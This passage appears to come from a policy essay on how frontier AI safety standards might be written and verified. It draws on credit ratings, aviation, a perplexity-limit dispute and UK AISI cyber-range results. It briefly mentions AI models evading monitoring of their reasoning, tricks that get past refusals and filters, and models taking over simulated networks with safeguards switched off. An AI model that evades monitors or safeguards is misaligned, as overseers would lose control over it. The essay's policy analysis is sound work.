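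Congress has shown some interest in private checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the long draft behind the FRONTIER Act, has a subtitle on independent verification.

### What happened to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when private companies compete to certify their own customers. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. From 1975 the SEC recognised certain agencies and used their ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. This was close to the system Ball describes, in which the government approves private assessors and a favourable assessment brings a legal advantage.

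Moody's started charging borrowers for ratings in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974, which created almost a natural experiment. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's started charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

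More competition did not help either. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that in the industries where a third agency, Fitch, grew most, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

The rating agencies' worst failure was on securities built from home loans. Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and eventually downgraded 83% of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Conflicts of interest were only part of the cause. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, as did many investors who had no reason to flatter the banks. But the agencies also knew that a bank that disliked one agency's preliminary opinion could take its business to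 another.

A developer could do the same even if every verifier were honest. Suppose each verifier has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that quietly asks five verifiers and publishes the most favorable result has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting a wrong pass. The true figure would be lower, because verifiers would use similar tests and so make some of the same mistakes. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they consulted would help a great deal.

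The pressure to be lenient could be stronger in frontier AI than it was in finance, because a verifier with two large clients would lose half its income if one left. Europe's notified bodies for medical devices have the same conflict of interest, and they have had serious failures even though they have many more clients.

Hadfield and Clark would have the government withdraw the licences of lenient regulators. That should work for cars, which crash often enough to reveal careless regulation, but AI catastrophes are so rare that a careless regulator's clients could have as clean a record as a careful one's. Officials would need another way to judge regulators, such as checking whether they catch faults the government has planted in a test model. This could work, but the government would again need its own experts.

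A government could also change who picks the verifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a test of this in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

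The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive people. Even so, legislators could copy most of the experiment's design at little cost. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public agency would assign their verifiers and repeat a sample of the tests. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would have assigned rating agencies to new securities. The final law only asked the SEC to study the idea, and borrowers still choose the agencies that rate them.

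Assigning verifiers by lot requires more than one competent verifier, and frontier AI may not have enough of them yet.

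## Should one body write the whole standard, or should the parts be divided?

Aviation regulators limit how often an airliner's systems may fail catastrophically, while industry committees wrote DO-178, the standard for developing the software in those systems. Frontier AI could divide the work similarly, because a safety standard has at least six parts and the best author can differ from one part to the next. Schuett and colleagues make a related point, that the right level of detail can differ between requirements.

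| Part of the standard | Kind of choice | Who knows most | Who gains from a lenient answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of risk | Value judgement | Nobody in particular, though experts can explain the consequences | Developers, and customers who want new models soon |
| Quantity measured | Mainly technical | Developers and outside researchers | Developers whose strengths it misses |
| Threshold | Both | Developers and government testers | Developers whose next model is close to it |
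| Required safeguard | Mainly technical | Developers | Developers, and users who dislike refusals |
| Test method | Mainly technical | Testers who have seen several companies' models | Developers, and any testers they pay |
| Revision schedule | Both | Testers, who notice when a test stops working | Whoever the current version suits |

Developers gain from leniency in every row, but their knowledge varies from row to row. They know far more than anyone else about which safeguards work on their own models, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept. The case for taking a decision away from developers is therefore strongest when the decision is how much risk is acceptable.

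### Fixing the acceptable risk first

Measurement can't determine how much risk is acceptable, so Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage procedure in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority first sets the highest failure rate it will allow and the conditions in which that limit applies. Engineers then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is within the limit. If the engineers went first, they could choose a limit that the system happened to meet.

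Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where the limit for each possible catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. European regulators explain in their guidance that this limit was based on past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number they admit was arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each one a limit of one per billion hours (10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9).

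This history only partly supports Levy and Perl. The limit is a value judgement and comes before the tests, but regulators and engineers, not voters, chose it. They also had a long record of accidents, which let them choose it sensibly.

Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft, so engineers combine the failure rates of separate parts instead. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the combined rate is one crash in a billion hours.

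Neither method works for frontier AI yet. There is no record of catastrophes to count, and the safeguards aren't independent, since a trick that gets past a model's own refusals may also get past the filter around it. Levy and Perl's method, which makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often the system then goes wrong, doesn't solve these problems. It suits hazards such as sun glare confusing a car's braking system, but Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks. They also concede that one of their statistical assumptions often fails when they add random typing errors to a language model's input.

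A limit that nobody can check also encourages wishful estimates. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

A manufacturer can also escape a strict limit by rating a hazard as less serious. For normal flight, Boeing rated unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software as "major", two steps below catastrophic, so the billion-hour limit did not apply. Two crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people.

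These are good reasons not to copy aviation's number, but I don't think they justify letting developers choose their own. SaferAI found that all twelve developers it assessed did badly at stating one. A legislature could name the harms it cares about and set a rough limit for each. Even a rough limit would block some releases. If a developer's own best estimate of the risk of catastrophe were 1 in 50 a year, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would stop the release, even if the true risk might be as high as 1 in 20 or as low as 1 in 200.

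### Whom the public trusts

Americans don't seem to want developers to decide alone, but many don't trust the government to decide well either. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It asked how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. It also asked whether they worried more that government regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough.

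| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies | 59% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, rather than develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules, though some may have been thinking mainly of their privacy. When asked who should run safety tests, 72% of respondents chose independent experts.

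Frontier models are also sold around the world. In 2025, Pew asked about 28,000 people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

All three polls predate the events of 2026, and none asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept. That question is hard to ask well in a short survey, because few people have a considered view on whether 1 in 1,000 is much worse than 1 in 10,000. A panel of randomly chosen citizens who spent several weekends questioning experts could give legislators a better answer.

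### The dispute over perplexity

The choice of what to measure can determine whose model has to stop first, even though it looks like a job for engineers. Two rival developers began to argue about this in public in November 2026.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for things like solving problems.

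Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use the measure in shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of roughly 2, but does not know what they will be.

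He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

A single limit based on loss has some clear advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, accepts that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred loss to compute for this reason. A limit on general ability could also slow the arrival of dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

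Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss.

The first is that loss ignores what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of capability:

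| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, explains.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could, with little effort, make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be highly capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might miss a subtle change to the training data.

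His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit (range 16 to 34). Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models, especially if companies put all their effort into methods the limit doesn't cover.

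Both companies have a stake in this argument. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), a post on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. A limit of 0.75 would stop only the second model. Anthropic would therefore have reason to dislike a simple limit even if Kaplan's technical objections were wrong. OpenAI proposed a measure that it has tracked privately for years on its own code.

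Most of this has a technical fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for every company. It could also measure loss per character instead of per token. They worry more that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, then catch up quickly once it was lifted. They still think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki did not name one, and according to The Rupture Brief, neither did Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in their follow-up essay for OpenAI on 30 November.

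I think Kaplan's objections rule out using perplexity alone, but not using it as an early warning that triggers fuller tests. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also want limits beyond perplexity, so the two sides partly agree. However, none of these measures determines how well people must be able to monitor a model before developers may go further. That depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the companies have not asked anyone outside to decide how much is acceptable.

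### How quickly a test wears out

A test helps to compare models only if some do better on it than others. Britain's AISI runs its cyber tests on "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over, and has seen these tests stop distinguishing between models within months.

One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

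| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

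Shah (2026) quotes the May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), except for the number of runs, which comes from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. AISI built it in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave it stronger security controls and did not plant a way in. Building it took five months, and AISI expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

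Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that somebody using the public version could break into a real company. Zero Energy also can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a better hacker than GPT-6 Astra, since neither failed a completed run. But the result does show that models can go from failing every time to succeeding every time in one generation, which gives testers almost no warning.

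If an ISO committee had written the range The Last Ones into a standard in April 2026, the first scheduled review would come in 2031, but AISI needed a harder range within weeks.

A range that models have beaten can still be useful. If a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can take over a hardened network, Zero Energy still shows which models need them, but not which of those models need the strictest ones. The threshold can therefore outlast the test, so the two should be in separate documents. Legislators or regulators can keep the threshold in a formal rule, while testers keep the method in a document they can revise within days.

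This gives testers a lot of power, because using a harder range effectively raises the threshold. They could limit the problem by running the old and new ranges on the same models and publishing the comparison.

### One cyber threshold in a divided scheme

Suppose a legislature decides to tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that criminals will use a particular model to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It chooses the harm and the number after public hearings, and developers can give evidence but don't vote. These figures are invented, as are the others below except AISI's results.

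A panel of security experts then estimates that, without safeguards, 20 criminal groups a year would try such an attack and the model would give each a 5% chance of success. That is one expected disaster a year (20 × 0.05), so safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of about 1,000.

The developer chooses the safeguards, because it knows its system best. It proposes a filter that stops 90% of the groups, monitoring that catches 90% of those that get past it, and identity checks that keep out 90% of the rest. If all three work as promised, the expected number of disasters falls to 0.001 a year (1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which just meets the limit.

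Outside testers check those claims with the safeguards switched on. They find that attackers skilled enough to beat the filter also evade the monitoring half the time. That raises the expected number to 0.005 a year (1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1), five times the limit. The developer then has to improve its safeguards or restrict access further before release. Regulators could let private companies compete to do this checking, as proposals for regulatory markets suggest, but the legislature would still set the limit.

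The regulator also needs a threshold for which models require the safeguards, which might be a more than 5% chance per attempt of taking over a hardened network unaided. Choosing that figure is partly a value judgement, since a lower one would catch more dangerous models but also burden more harmless ones. Engineers can then work out how many attempts the test needs. A model would have to fail 59 times in a row for testers to be 95% confident that its success rate was below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would put it far above the threshold. Twelve straight failures would not be enough to exempt a weaker model, because its true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

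Some details that seem technical, such as the spending limit for each test run, would also need the regulator's approval. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about $50 in computing power. If testers had stopped every run at $20, they might well have recorded no successes and reported that the model was safe. The limit should depend on what real attackers can spend, which the developer has a reason to underestimate.

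Government testers would write the test, keep the network's details secret and replace the test whenever models began to always pass or always fail. Developers could challenge the method but not veto it. The regulator would review the 5% threshold every year, and the legislature would revisit its own limit every few years or after a serious incident.

The best argument for having one author is that these numbers depend on each other. If cheaper models brought in 200 criminal groups instead of 20, the three safeguards that had only just met the risk limit would leave ten times the permitted risk, even though each author had done its part correctly. The EU already has a version of this problem, since its legislators required risk to be "acceptable" and left a standards committee to argue about what risk meant. Someone therefore has to check that the parts are still consistent. The regulator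 is the obvious choice, because it can order the experts to redo their estimate and hold up a release while they do it.
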